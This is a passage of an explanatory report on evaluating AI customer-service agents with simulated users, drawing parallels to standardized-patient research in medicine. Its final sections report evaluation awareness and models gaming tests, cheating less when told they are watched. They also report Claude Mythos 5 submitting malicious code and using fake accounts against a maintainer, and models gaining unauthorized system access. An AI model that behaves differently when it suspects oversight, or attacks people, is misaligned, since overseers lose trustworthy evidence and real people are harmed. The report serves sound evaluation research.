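The first mean comes from the large simulation. The second comes from tasks run with both people and the simulator, and estimates the simulator's average error. Statisticians call a general version of this method prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks with a simulator, ten times each, and succeeds 75% of the time. It then attempts another 200 tasks from the same source, once each with a person and ten times each with the simulator. On these 200 tasks, it succeeds 64% of the time with people and 76% with the simulator. Subtracting this 12-point difference from the original 75% gives a corrected rate of 63%.

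The standard error depends on how much the simulated scores vary between tasks and how much the differences vary:

standard error = √(SD of simulated scores² / N + SD of differences² / n)

Here N is the 1,000 tasks in the large simulation and n is the 200 tasks that people also played. If the standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.36, the standard error is √(0.32² / 1,000 + 0.36² / 200), or 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 68%. The 200 human conversations alone would give an estimate of 64% with a standard error of 3.4 points. To reach 2.7 points without the simulator, the developer would need about 300 human conversations, or about 100 more.

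The saving depends on whether the simulator succeeds and fails on the same tasks as people, and a similar average is not enough. Chance also limits the saving, because two people with the same task will sometimes get different outcomes. If the simulator had played each task only once, its scores would be noisier, the standard error in this example would rise to about 3.6 points, and the developer would do slightly better to ignore the simulator. Newer versions of the method prevent this by giving the simulated scores less weight when they predict human results poorly. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) explains that the improvement then depends on the correlation between predictions and real outcomes.

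*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. If the simulated scores explain a share R² of the variation in human outcomes, the number of people needed falls by about the same share. For example, if the correlation is 0.66, R² is 0.44, and a very large simulation could reduce the human sample from 200 to about 112. The formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 human cases.

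The correction applies only to the people, agent and simulator in the sample. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, they would have estimated a correction close to zero for their 18 tasks and overestimated the success rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English by almost 11 points. A developer who changes the agent's model also needs new human conversations.

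If role-players provide the human sample, the corrected figure estimates the agent's success with role-players. Estimating its success with real customers is harder because they bring their own problems rather than tasks from the benchmark. The developer would have to take a random sample of real requests, determine whether the agent resolved each one, and turn each request into a task for the simulator. Each task could include only what the customer knew at the start, because anything the customer learned or decided during the conversation would give the simulator an advantage the customer didn't have.

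## Comparisons of ratings by simulated and real people

Ratings by standardized patients and language models are useful if real patients or customers would be about as satisfied, or would at least prefer the same doctor or agent.

### Doctors rated by real and standardized patients

In *Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients*, Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) had real and standardized patients rate 100 primary care doctors around Rochester, New York. The doctors agreed to receive two unannounced standardized patients within a year. One portrayed typical heartburn, and the other portrayed vaguer chest pain, several unexplained symptoms and moderate distress. After each visit, the standardized patient rated the doctor from 1 to 5 on five statements, for example that the doctor had offered options and encouraged questions, giving a total between 5 and 25.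 In the doctors' waiting rooms, 4,746 real patients rated their doctor on the same statements.

| | Real patients | Standardized patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per doctor | About 49 | 2 |
| Average total | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Reliability of a single rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a doctor's average | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Ratings needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 120 | 14 |

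Real and standardized patients ranked the doctors quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.28. At that correlation, if an insurer gave bonuses to the top 24 of the 96 doctors rated by both, only about 9 doctors would win under both sets of ratings, compared with 6 by chance.

Some of this disagreement is random error. The uncorrected correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, and the highest possible given their reliabilities is √(0.78 × 0.57), or 0.67. Dividing 0.30 by 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of 0.45. Fiscella and colleagues report 0.47, presumably because they used unrounded figures. So even error-free ratings from the two groups would share only about a fifth of their variance. This estimate is imprecise because the study had only 96 doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, or 0.16 to 0.71 after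 correction. Fiscella and colleagues also cite a Canadian study of 26 residents that found a corrected correlation of 0.51.

The real patients gave their ratings before seeing the doctor that day, while the standardized patients gave theirs right after the visit. To check whether this explained the disagreement, the researchers had both groups complete a second questionnaire after their visits to 57 of the doctors. The correlation between the groups was again low, at 0.26. Within each group, the two questionnaires correlated much more strongly, at 0.89 for standardized patients and 0.74 for real ones. A doctor's score therefore depended more on which group gave the rating than on which questionnaire the group used.

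Fiscella and colleagues acknowledge that no external standard can show which group was right. Just over half of the real patients had been with their doctor for more than five years. Patients who dislike a doctor often leave, and those who stay may get used to the doctor's manner. The standardized patients had no such history, and each made at least 25 visits, so they could compare many doctors. Fiscella and colleagues consider the standardized patients' ratings more objective, though narrower, partly because a single rating from a standardized patient was much more reliable than one from a real patient.

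Higher reliability is weak support for that view. Standardized patients may agree with each other because they had similar training, and there were only five of them. Real patients may disagree because they need different things from a doctor, in which case the calculation counts some real differences in how well the doctor serves them as error. Standardized patients can report how a doctor treats a stranger on a first visit but, unlike real patients, they can't report whether the doctor supports patients through years of illness.

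### Language models as raters

Zhou and colleagues asked their role-players to complete a survey after each τ-bench conversation, then had GPT-5.1 answer the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the interaction much higher than the role-players did. On whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), its ratings were 1.11 points higher on average, more than half the width of the scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion 0.15 points lower than people did. Zhou and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 because its overall agreement with people was close to average for the models they tested, and they report that other models generally show similar patterns.

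On a 100-point scale of this agreement, GPT-5.1 scores 72.1, the best model 78.3 and other people 97.4. The human score seems too high to describe individual ratings. If it described them, two people's answers would differ by less than 3% of the scale on average, although one step on a question with three to five options is at least 25% of the scale. The human score probably compares group averages, in which individual disagreements cancel out. If so, the gap between people and models is smaller than these scores suggest.

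The bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in Rochester, where simulated patients gave harsher ratings than real ones. The difference may be partly because most of the Rochester patients had chosen their doctor and stayed, so loyalty may have raised their ratings. The human role-players in Zhou and colleagues' study had no such loyalty, because they had to use whatever agent the experiment gave them.

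The raters' experiences also differed. A standardized patient sits through the visit, but GPT-5.1 only read someone else's conversation, so it did not have to wait for replies or type the same details twice. The role-players also saw some of the agent's intermediate steps, and some said these made its answers seem long-winded. This explanation fits the task completion results, where GPT-5.1's ratings were not generous, because a reader can largely judge from the text whether the agent finished the job. GPT-5.1 may also have rated the agent's prose as natural because it writes in a similar way. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people to rate conversations they had only read. If those people's ratings were as generous as GPT-5.1's, the cause would be reading the conversation without taking part, rather than anything peculiar to language models.

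Standardized patients sometimes give higher marks than physicians. *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006) reports on 52 medical students in Calgary who went through eight physical examination stations. Physicians marked six stations, and standardized patients marked the other two, on examining the knee and the spleen. The average mark was 90.4% from standardized patients and 82.2% from physicians, and the correlation between a student's two averages was 0.4. Higher marks from physicians predicted better results on a later written examination, but marks from standardized patients did not predict the results.

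McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that standardized patients could not distinguish students who understood an examination from those who had only learned its steps. The study can't establish this because the two groups of examiners marked different stations, and the knee and spleen stations may have been easier. An average of two stations is also less reliable than an average of six, which would weaken its correlation with scores on any other examination. Still, Luck and Peabody's actors also erred in doctors' favor when recording what they had done. Standardized patients therefore seem lenient on technical skills compared with experts or recordings, but harsher than long-standing patients on a doctor's manner.

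McLaughlin and colleagues discuss a proposal to have patients or standardized patients rate communication and physicians rate problem-solving. A developer could similarly check an agent's actions in the database and have people rate how it treats them.

### Ranking assistants with simulated users

Zhou and colleagues had people rate only one agent, so they could not test whether a language model's ratings put agents in the right order. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) could test this in *SimulatorArena* because 107 people talked to nine assistants. The people chose a mathematics problem to work on with an assistant as tutor, or a document to write, such as an email or a blog post. They then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The dataset contains 909 conversations.

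For each of these conversations, GPT-4o played the same user with the same problem or topic. Another version of GPT-4o then read the simulated conversation and rated the assistant. Some simulators also had a profile of the real user, which could include what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. The best profile for tutoring described only the interaction style, while the best for documents included all of this information.

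The table gives rank correlations between the simulated and human ratings. The middle row uses ratings averaged within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type.

| Ratings compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
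| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasize the middle row and conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation, at less than 3% of the cost. A developer choosing an assistant needs the bottom row, where the simulators did very well at tutoring, with or without a profile, and poorly at documents.

The poor result for documents is partly due to how similarly people rated most of the assistants. Seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order may have been largely due to chance. The other two, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, scored 7.45 and 5.92. When Dou and colleagues calculated an ordinary correlation, which takes account of the size of the differences, it was 0.93 for the nine assistants. The simulator could detect a bad assistant but could not rank the seven good ones.

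Differences between people's ratings also limit how well any simulator could predict the rating of a single conversation. Dou and colleagues found 34 cases in which two people had worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant. In 56% of them, the two ratings differed by more than one point, and in 35%, only one person reached the correct answer. A correlation of 0.36 is too low for judging one conversation, but even a second person's rating might not have predicted the first person's very well.

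Leaked information may exaggerate the gain from profiles, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to reproduce. A profile could include how the person expressed frustration or how much trouble they had with each concept. If a poor tutor left someone confused and annoyed, the simulator would be instructed to act confused or annoyed with the same tutor, and its low rating would partly repeat the person's original reaction. A better check would use a profile from a person's conversation with one assistant to predict their rating of another.

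For documents, telling the simulator only how long its messages should be gave a correlation of 0.71 across the 27 groups, about the same as giving it the full profile. For tutoring, the simulator whose messages GPT-4o found hardest to tell from a real user's had a correlation of 0.63, well below the best simulator's. Dou and colleagues note that simulators resembling people more closely did not always agree better with their ratings.

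They then used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants, including several newer ones. For interaction quality in document writing, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. The real patients in Rochester also rarely used the lower part of the scale, and it took about 120 of them to rate a doctor with a reliability of 0.90. If an AI rater gives nearly every assistant a 9, a developer will need many conversations to tell them apart, and small peculiarities of the rater can determine how they rank.

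### When people and the database disagree

τ-bench's database check avoids a rater's generosity but can conflict with the customer's own view. Zhou and colleagues' role-players considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes. Of the conversations that passed, they considered 33% to be failures or only partial successes.

The agent passed 63.6% of the 495 conversations with people, which gives roughly these numbers:

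| Database check | People said it succeeded | People said it failed or partly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 211 | 104 |
| Failed | 127 | 53 |

People's ratings matched the database check in only about 53% of conversations, slightly less often than if the two had been unrelated. The overall success rates were still similar, at 68% according to people and 64% according to the database, so a developer who compared only these averages would miss almost all of the disagreement.

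The check was probably right about some of the 104 conversations in the top right of the table. In the survey, people could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy it clearly explained. Refusing a refund is correct if the airline doesn't allow one, and 81% of the conversations that people put in this category passed the check. The published percentages and measure of association are consistent with each other if about 60 of the 104 were refusals of this kind. With the refusals excluded, people judged roughly 83% of the passed conversations and 77% of the failed ones to be successes, so the check was still a poor indicator of whether customers thought they had got what they wanted.

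People may have considered so many failures successes for several possible reasons, and only some of them count against τ-bench. Some of the tasks had faulty answer keys. A role-player may also have forgotten one of the requests and left satisfied. But role-players could not see the database. If the agent said it had exchanged Maria Keller's lamp but didn't mention that it had also exchanged her kettle by mistake, the person playing her would have no way of knowing.

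The same limitation affects the other ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated passed and failed conversations almost identically on all eight survey questions, including efficiency and overall performance. They correctly conclude that the database check doesn't capture the quality of the interaction. But the role-players never received a parcel, and a real customer who found the wrong items in one a week later would probably lower their rating. An expert would have to review the disputed conversations alongside the agent's actions to find out how often the database check was wrong and how often the person was.

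Neither the database check nor people's judgment is therefore enough by itself, much as with the two kinds of patient in Rochester. The database more reliably shows whether the right order changed, while people can better judge whether dealing with the agent was tedious. Training an agent only on the database check doesn't reward it for improving the experience.

### Checklists and expertise

Medical educators have long argued about whether fixed scoring rules penalize the best candidates. A checklist gives credit for listed questions and actions, but an experienced doctor may reach the diagnosis with fewer questions. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) provided the best-known evidence for this criticism. The study used two psychiatry stations, and many educators took from it the general rule that rating scales detect growing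 expertise and checklists do not.

In a further study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues looked for what the checklists were missing. They recorded 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians interviewing two standardized patients each, and classified everything the interviewers said. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the physicians'. The physicians' other remarks included summaries, expressions of empathy and information for the patient, which a checklist that counts questions would ignore. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to count, so a longer checklist might not solve the problem.

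Later evidence suggests that the general rule was too broad. Wood and Pugh analyzed 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist and rating-scale scores rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in rating-scale scores but not in checklist scores.

Checklists can also work well with practising doctors. In *Performance-based assessment in continuing medical education for general practitioners*, Jansen, Scherpbier and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 71 Dutch general practitioners to take a test either before or after training in technical skills. The average checklist score for injecting a shoulder was 39% without training and 74% with it. Across the four skills tested, checklist scores correlated with general ratings of the same performances at 0.60 to 0.87. The correlation was lowest for resuscitation, and the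 researchers suggest that the checklist for that skill may have left out something relevant.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Every competent doctor should follow certain steps when giving a shoulder injection, so a checklist describes good performance fairly well, but two good psychiatric interviews can differ considerably. In customer service, looking up an order is more like the injection, while finding an acceptable alternative for a customer whose first choice is unavailable is more like the interview.

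An agent can also lose marks for a solution that the test's author did not think of. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic, the model's developer, on how the model handled airline tasks in τ²-bench. The policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, and the agent had to refuse such requests to pass. But the policy let passengers change their cabin class and allowed changes to flights in other classes. The model therefore upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

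This resembles the complaint about checklists, because the agent got no credit for helping the customer more than the expected answer would have. But the airline presumably wrote its rule to prevent such changes, so it might also consider the workaround a failure. The customer's rating and a score based on the company's rule would disagree even if both were perfectly reliable. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the workaround when the policy included an explicit statement that it was meant to rule out every way of making a change.

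## Tests that the doctor or the AI model recognizes as tests

Medical students who know that a patient is acting may try harder than they would with real patients. Their scores then show what they can do, which medical researchers call competence, rather than what they usually do, which the researchers call performance. An AI model may also recognize a test, and its developers then have to ask whether it behaves differently outside the test.

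### The same cases in practice and in an examination

In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues tested the same doctors on the same four cases twice, first covertly and then openly. In January 1988 they asked all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg to accept standardized patients in their practices and to take an examination later, and 137 (31%) agreed. For financial reasons, the researchers chose 39 of them, most of whom worked within 30 km of the university. Three took part in a pilot, and 34 of the other 36 completed both parts of the study.

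The cases were a tension headache, acute diarrhea, shoulder pain and a check-up for type 2 diabetes. Three actors learned each case. The actors began visiting at least a year after the doctors had agreed to take part. The doctors had been told to report anyone they suspected of being an actor, but they detected none in 156 visits. Five months later, the doctors came to the medical school and met the same cases in rooms fitted out like consulting rooms, each time with an actor they had not seen before. The researchers told them to do their best, that there was no time pressure, and that the quality of the consultations would count, not the quantity.

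Dutch national standards sort a doctor's possible actions into three kinds. For a headache, asking where the pain is located is obligatory, measuring blood pressure is intermediate (not essential but harmless), and ordering laboratory tests is superfluous. The table gives averages across all four cases.

| | In practice | In the examination | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 12.0 |
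| Intermediate actions (of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| All actions (total score) | 54.7 | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 | 16.9 |

The total score was 49% higher in the examination than in practice, but superfluous actions made up about two fifths of the difference. Obligatory actions were 32% higher, at 72% of the standard compared with 55%. A doctor who asks an obligatory question in the examination but omits it in practice evidently knows to ask it, so more teaching on that question would probably not help.

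Consultations in the examination also lasted 44% longer. Doctors performed about 1.4 actions per minute in practice and 1.5 in the examination, so the extra time could account for nearly all of the extra actions. Because the examination removed time pressure as well as secrecy, the study can't show how much of the increase came from knowing that the patient was an actor. Rethans and colleagues say it would be interesting to repeat the examination with time pressure.

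The increase matters more to an examination board because the doctors who scored highest in the examination did not tend to score highest in practice. The correlation between the two total scores was −0.04, and for obligatory actions it was 0.00. With 34 doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, so a weak positive relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely for these cases. All 34 were practicing doctors, so the study does not rule out that an examination could identify students who lack basic skills.

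Rethans and colleagues found a stronger correlation between practice and examination (0.45) when they measured efficiency per unit of time, which is the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory divided by the length of the consultations. They conclude that competence does predict performance if examiners consider efficiency and time.

That conclusion seems too strong. Consultation length alone had a correlation of 0.49 between the examination and practice, while the share of obligatory actions alone had almost no correlation. In the examination, the standard deviation of that share was only about 7% of its average, compared with 29% for length, so the combined measure mostly reflects how long a doctor takes. The result shows that doctors who are quick in practice are also quick in an examination, but it is much weaker evidence that an examination can identify the doctors who treat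 patients well.

Rethans and colleagues also acknowledge that four cases are too few to generalize from. Leaving out the diabetes case raises the correlation from −0.04 to 0.29 for the total score and from 0.45 to 0.77 for efficiency per unit of time. In practice, doctors completed 34% of the obligatory actions for diabetes, compared with 58% to 69% for the other cases. They explained that they would normally spread the work on a chronic disease over several visits. An actor who comes once can't observe the later visits, so the test itself caused part of the apparent shortfall.

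### When doctors recognize the actor

Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011), in *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, compared covert tests of one group with open tests of another by combining two earlier studies that used the same actors and cases. In one study, the actors covertly visited 111 board-certified internists. In the other, 59 fourth-year medical students examined the actors, knowing they were actors. Each actor mentioned a medical warning sign and a contextual one, a hint that something in the patient's life was affecting their care.

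The internists did worse than the students on all three outcomes. Their odds were 0.45 times the students' odds for following up the medical sign, 0.66 times for following up the contextual sign, and 0.43 times for planning appropriate care. For example, if 70% of the students had planned appropriate care, a ratio of 0.43 would mean that about 50% of the internists had.

The internists were more experienced than the students and also unaware of the test. Schwartz and colleagues argue that the difference in experience makes their estimate conservative. If internists are more competent than students and at least as motivated, the effect of covert testing must be larger than the observed difference. But medical students spend years preparing for encounters with standardized patients and may have learned more recently to follow up every hint, so they could do better than internists on this kind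 of test even if both groups knew about the actors. The comparison suggests that open examinations overestimate everyday care, but the study by Rethans and colleagues is better evidence because it tested the same doctors in both settings.

Some doctors on covert visits realize that the patient is an actor, so researchers can also compare detected visits with undetected ones. Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, sent two actors to each of 56 residents. One actor had high blood pressure and the other insomnia, both caused by drinking. The residents detected the actor in 45 of 104 visits, or 43%, and scored substantially higher in those visits. The most common giveaways were that the actor "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients.

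Attentive residents might both notice actors and give better care, which would produce this pattern even if detection had no effect. Kahan and colleagues therefore compared detected and undetected visits by the same resident, and again found higher scores in the detected ones. Stable differences between residents can't explain that result, but better care could still lead to detection, because a resident who asks more questions in a visit gets a higher score and also hears more answers that don't fit the role.

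Recognizing the actor may also have given residents a clue to the diagnosis. Doctors often can't find a cause for a real patient's insomnia, but a case written for an actor probably has a cause to find. A resident who recognizes the actor therefore has a reason to keep looking until the drinking comes up.

Detection made less difference in a trial on how drug advertising affects the treatment of depression. In the trial, 18 actors made 298 covert visits to 152 primary care doctors in three US cities. The actors described symptoms of depression or of difficulty adjusting to stress, so there was less for a suspicious doctor to uncover. When doctors strongly suspected that a patient was an actor, they were more likely to refer the patient to a mental health specialist, but their antidepressant prescriptions and follow-up did not differ. The doctors rarely believed that their suspicions had affected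 their behavior, though people are poor judges of this.

The same trial shows how much a detection rate depends on its definition. Doctors unambiguously detected the actor in 5% of visits and had at least some suspicion in 23.6%. They correctly identified the actor before or during the visit in 12.8%, which is probably the most useful figure because suspicion that arose after the visit can't have changed the consultation. According to *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), 48 of 128 articles on covert visits gave no information about detection, so their readers can't tell whether some of the scores came from doctors who knew about the test.

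### Case descriptions compared with covert visits

A vignette is a description of a case that a doctor works through. It is cheaper than a covert visit, but the doctor always knows that it is a test. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) describes an experiment with 20 doctors at two US veterans' medical centers. Actors covertly presented the doctors with eight cases covering four common conditions, and the doctors also answered matching vignettes. The average score, measured as the percentage of recommended steps taken, was 76.2% in the covert visits, 71.0% on the vignettes, and 65.6% when researchers scored the same visits from the doctors' notes.

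The vignettes did not produce the highest average score, which suggests that knowing about a test does not always raise scores. Doctors may have scored lower on the vignettes because it is easy to leave out routine steps when describing what they would do. The experiment supports using vignettes to estimate the quality of care in a group of doctors, as the paper recommends. The result concerns averages, so it does not contradict the near-zero correlation between individual doctors' scores in Limburg.

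A study in rural China found larger differences, though not on every measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, gave 370 village health workers in Yunnan Province a vignette about asthma. An interviewer acted as the patient, so the vignette was close to an open test with a standardized patient. Actors had already made covert visits with the same case to 104 of these health workers, chosen at random. The health workers prescribed something in 54% of the vignettes and 67% of the covert visits. The table describes those prescriptions.

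| Prescriptions that included | Vignette | Covert visit |
|---|---|---|
| The correct medicines | 10% | 12% |
| Only unnecessary medicines | 38% | 51% |
| Antibiotics, which the case did not require | 65% | 63% |
| Five or more drugs | 55% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues compared what the health workers did with what they knew how to do and had the medicines for, and found significant differences on 11 of 17 measures. They conclude that the workers' behavior contributes much more to poor prescribing than a shortage of medicines does. But the workers rarely prescribed the correct medicines in either setting, and the rates were about the same, so not knowing the right treatment was also a serious problem.

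The largest difference in the table comes partly from the method. The actors refused injections for safety reasons, while the vignette allowed them, and 65% of its prescriptions included one. For the vignette, researchers also asked health workers to assume they had any drug or equipment they needed. As in Limburg, the open test changed the working conditions as well as whether the doctor knew it was a test. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, researchers would have to keep the time, equipment and permitted treatments the same in both tests.

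### How often AI models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having a second language model, the judge, read the reasoning that the tested model writes before acting. The measured rate depends on what the judge counts, so rates from papers with different rules are not directly comparable. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the judge counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a simulated environment. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the judge must find clear evidence that the model recognizes an evaluation and ignore mere questions about what the user intends.

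Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organization that examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, and a simulated customer with a broken lamp might arouse less suspicion than a scenario about sabotage.

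Anthropic's own tests gave a much lower figure for the same model, as described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). One AI model examines the tested model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and another scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in a test without this affecting a decision.

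Measuring internal activity matters because a model may recognize a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people oversee models by reading their reasoning are weakening, some of them faster than expected. If models wrote about suspecting a test less often, that would therefore be poor evidence that they had become less suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

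Interpreting a high rate of suspicion in tests also requires knowing the rate in real use. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 95% of real conversations, it could hardly tell them apart, and its test results might represent its ordinary behavior well. If it suspected a test in only 1% of real conversations, it could behave differently in the two settings. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluations and real use appeared largely distinguishable from Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity.

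Once deployed, even a model that is good at telling tests from real conversations will often be wrong when it suspects a test, because real conversations are far more common. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is a test, and the model suspects 96% of tests and 1% of real conversations. Of 1 million conversations, it would correctly suspect 960 tests and wrongly suspect 9,990 real conversations, so more than nine in ten of the conversations it suspected would be with real people.

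A model may also reason during training about how its work will be graded. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that, at the start of reinforcement learning, such reasoning appeared in most of the long coding tasks whose instructions did not mention a grader. The rate did not increase much during training. In environments meant to train good conduct, it was about 5% by the end. Anthropic considers awareness of grading more worrying in these environments because it may undermine the company's oversight.

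### What gives a simulated user away

Anthropic's system card describes an audit in which an AI investigator plays the user and often invents the results of the model's tools. The audit ran about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Anthropic warns that these scenarios may not develop as real ones would, and that flaws in the simulated computer systems "can tip off the model".

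These giveaways resemble the ones that Kahan's residents noticed. An impossible date in a customer database is out of place in a real shop, much as an actor from the wrong social class was out of place in the clinic. A model may recognize τ-bench tasks even without such a flaw if it saw them in training.

The simulated customer's messages provide further clues. Google's detector recognized nearly all simulated shoppers by their flawless grammar and regular turn-taking. An agent has access to the same text, though it may not use these clues. A developer could find out by rewriting a simulator's messages in the style of human role-players, leaving the facts and the database unchanged, and checking whether the agent's suspicion falls. If it doesn't, the clues probably lie in the task or the database, and making the customer sound more human would not help.

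### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

The most direct test is to tell a model that it is being evaluated and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. One sentence added to the start of the instructions told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that sentence, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

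This experiment is better controlled than the medical ones in one respect, because a developer can run the same model on the same task with and without a clue. Kahan and colleagues could not control which actors the residents would detect. However, the experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint that good behavior was wanted. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a control sentence that requests good behavior without mentioning a test.

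Suspecting a test is also different from being told about one. On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice suspects that the model has mainly become better at avoiding recognizable traps, but one ordinary task is too little evidence to settle this.

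Evidence from other models is mixed. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness had only modestly affected Claude Sonnet 5's behavior so far. cheema complains that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published how often awareness influenced a choice but not whether it made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell how to adjust the model's test results.

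Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test.

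Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. An honest mistake therefore does not fully explain the attacks, and the model's remarks about simulation may have been partly an excuse for continuing with the task. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Models can also receive false information about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A developer who tells a model that a test is a simulation so that it will act freely is relying on that being true.

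Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A model that had learned not to attack people would make about as many attacks in the scenario as one that had learned to recognize this kind of test. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would have to vary how strongly the model suspects it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

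Recognizing a test seems to affect doctors more simply than it affects AI models. In Limburg, doctors did more of what they already did, at almost the same pace but for longer. This extra effort means an open test overestimates the quality of everyday care, but the doctor is trying to help the patient in both settings. A model that suspects a test may instead choose a different action, and its behavior can get better or worse. It might avoid a shortcut because someone is checking, or attack a stranger because it has concluded that the stranger isn't real.

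In customer service, the effect could be hard to notice. An agent might ask Maria Keller for a clear yes before exchanging her lamp because her orderly first message looks like a test, but skip the question with most real customers. Its test record on asking for consent would still be perfect. The published experiments mostly concern cheating and security, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary service.

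Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's bad conduct as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation, and the incidents with real systems support this recommendation. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may depend on that suspicion. Medical examiners face a milder version of this asymmetry. A doctor who tries hard in an examination and still can't take a history probably can't take one in practice, but a doctor who can may not bother to do so with real patients.

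### Making a test harder to recognize

Medical researchers reduce detection mainly by preparing the actor for the particular clinic. Kahan and colleagues advise matching the actor's behavior to what doctors expect and the actor's background to the clinic's patients. AI developers can similarly use a realism filter, a second model that reads each scenario or simulated message and rejects or rewrites any that seem artificial. The filter removes only the clues it can detect, so a tested model that detects more may still recognize a scenario as a test. The filter may also reject strange but realistic scenarios, since real customers sometimes write very odd messages.

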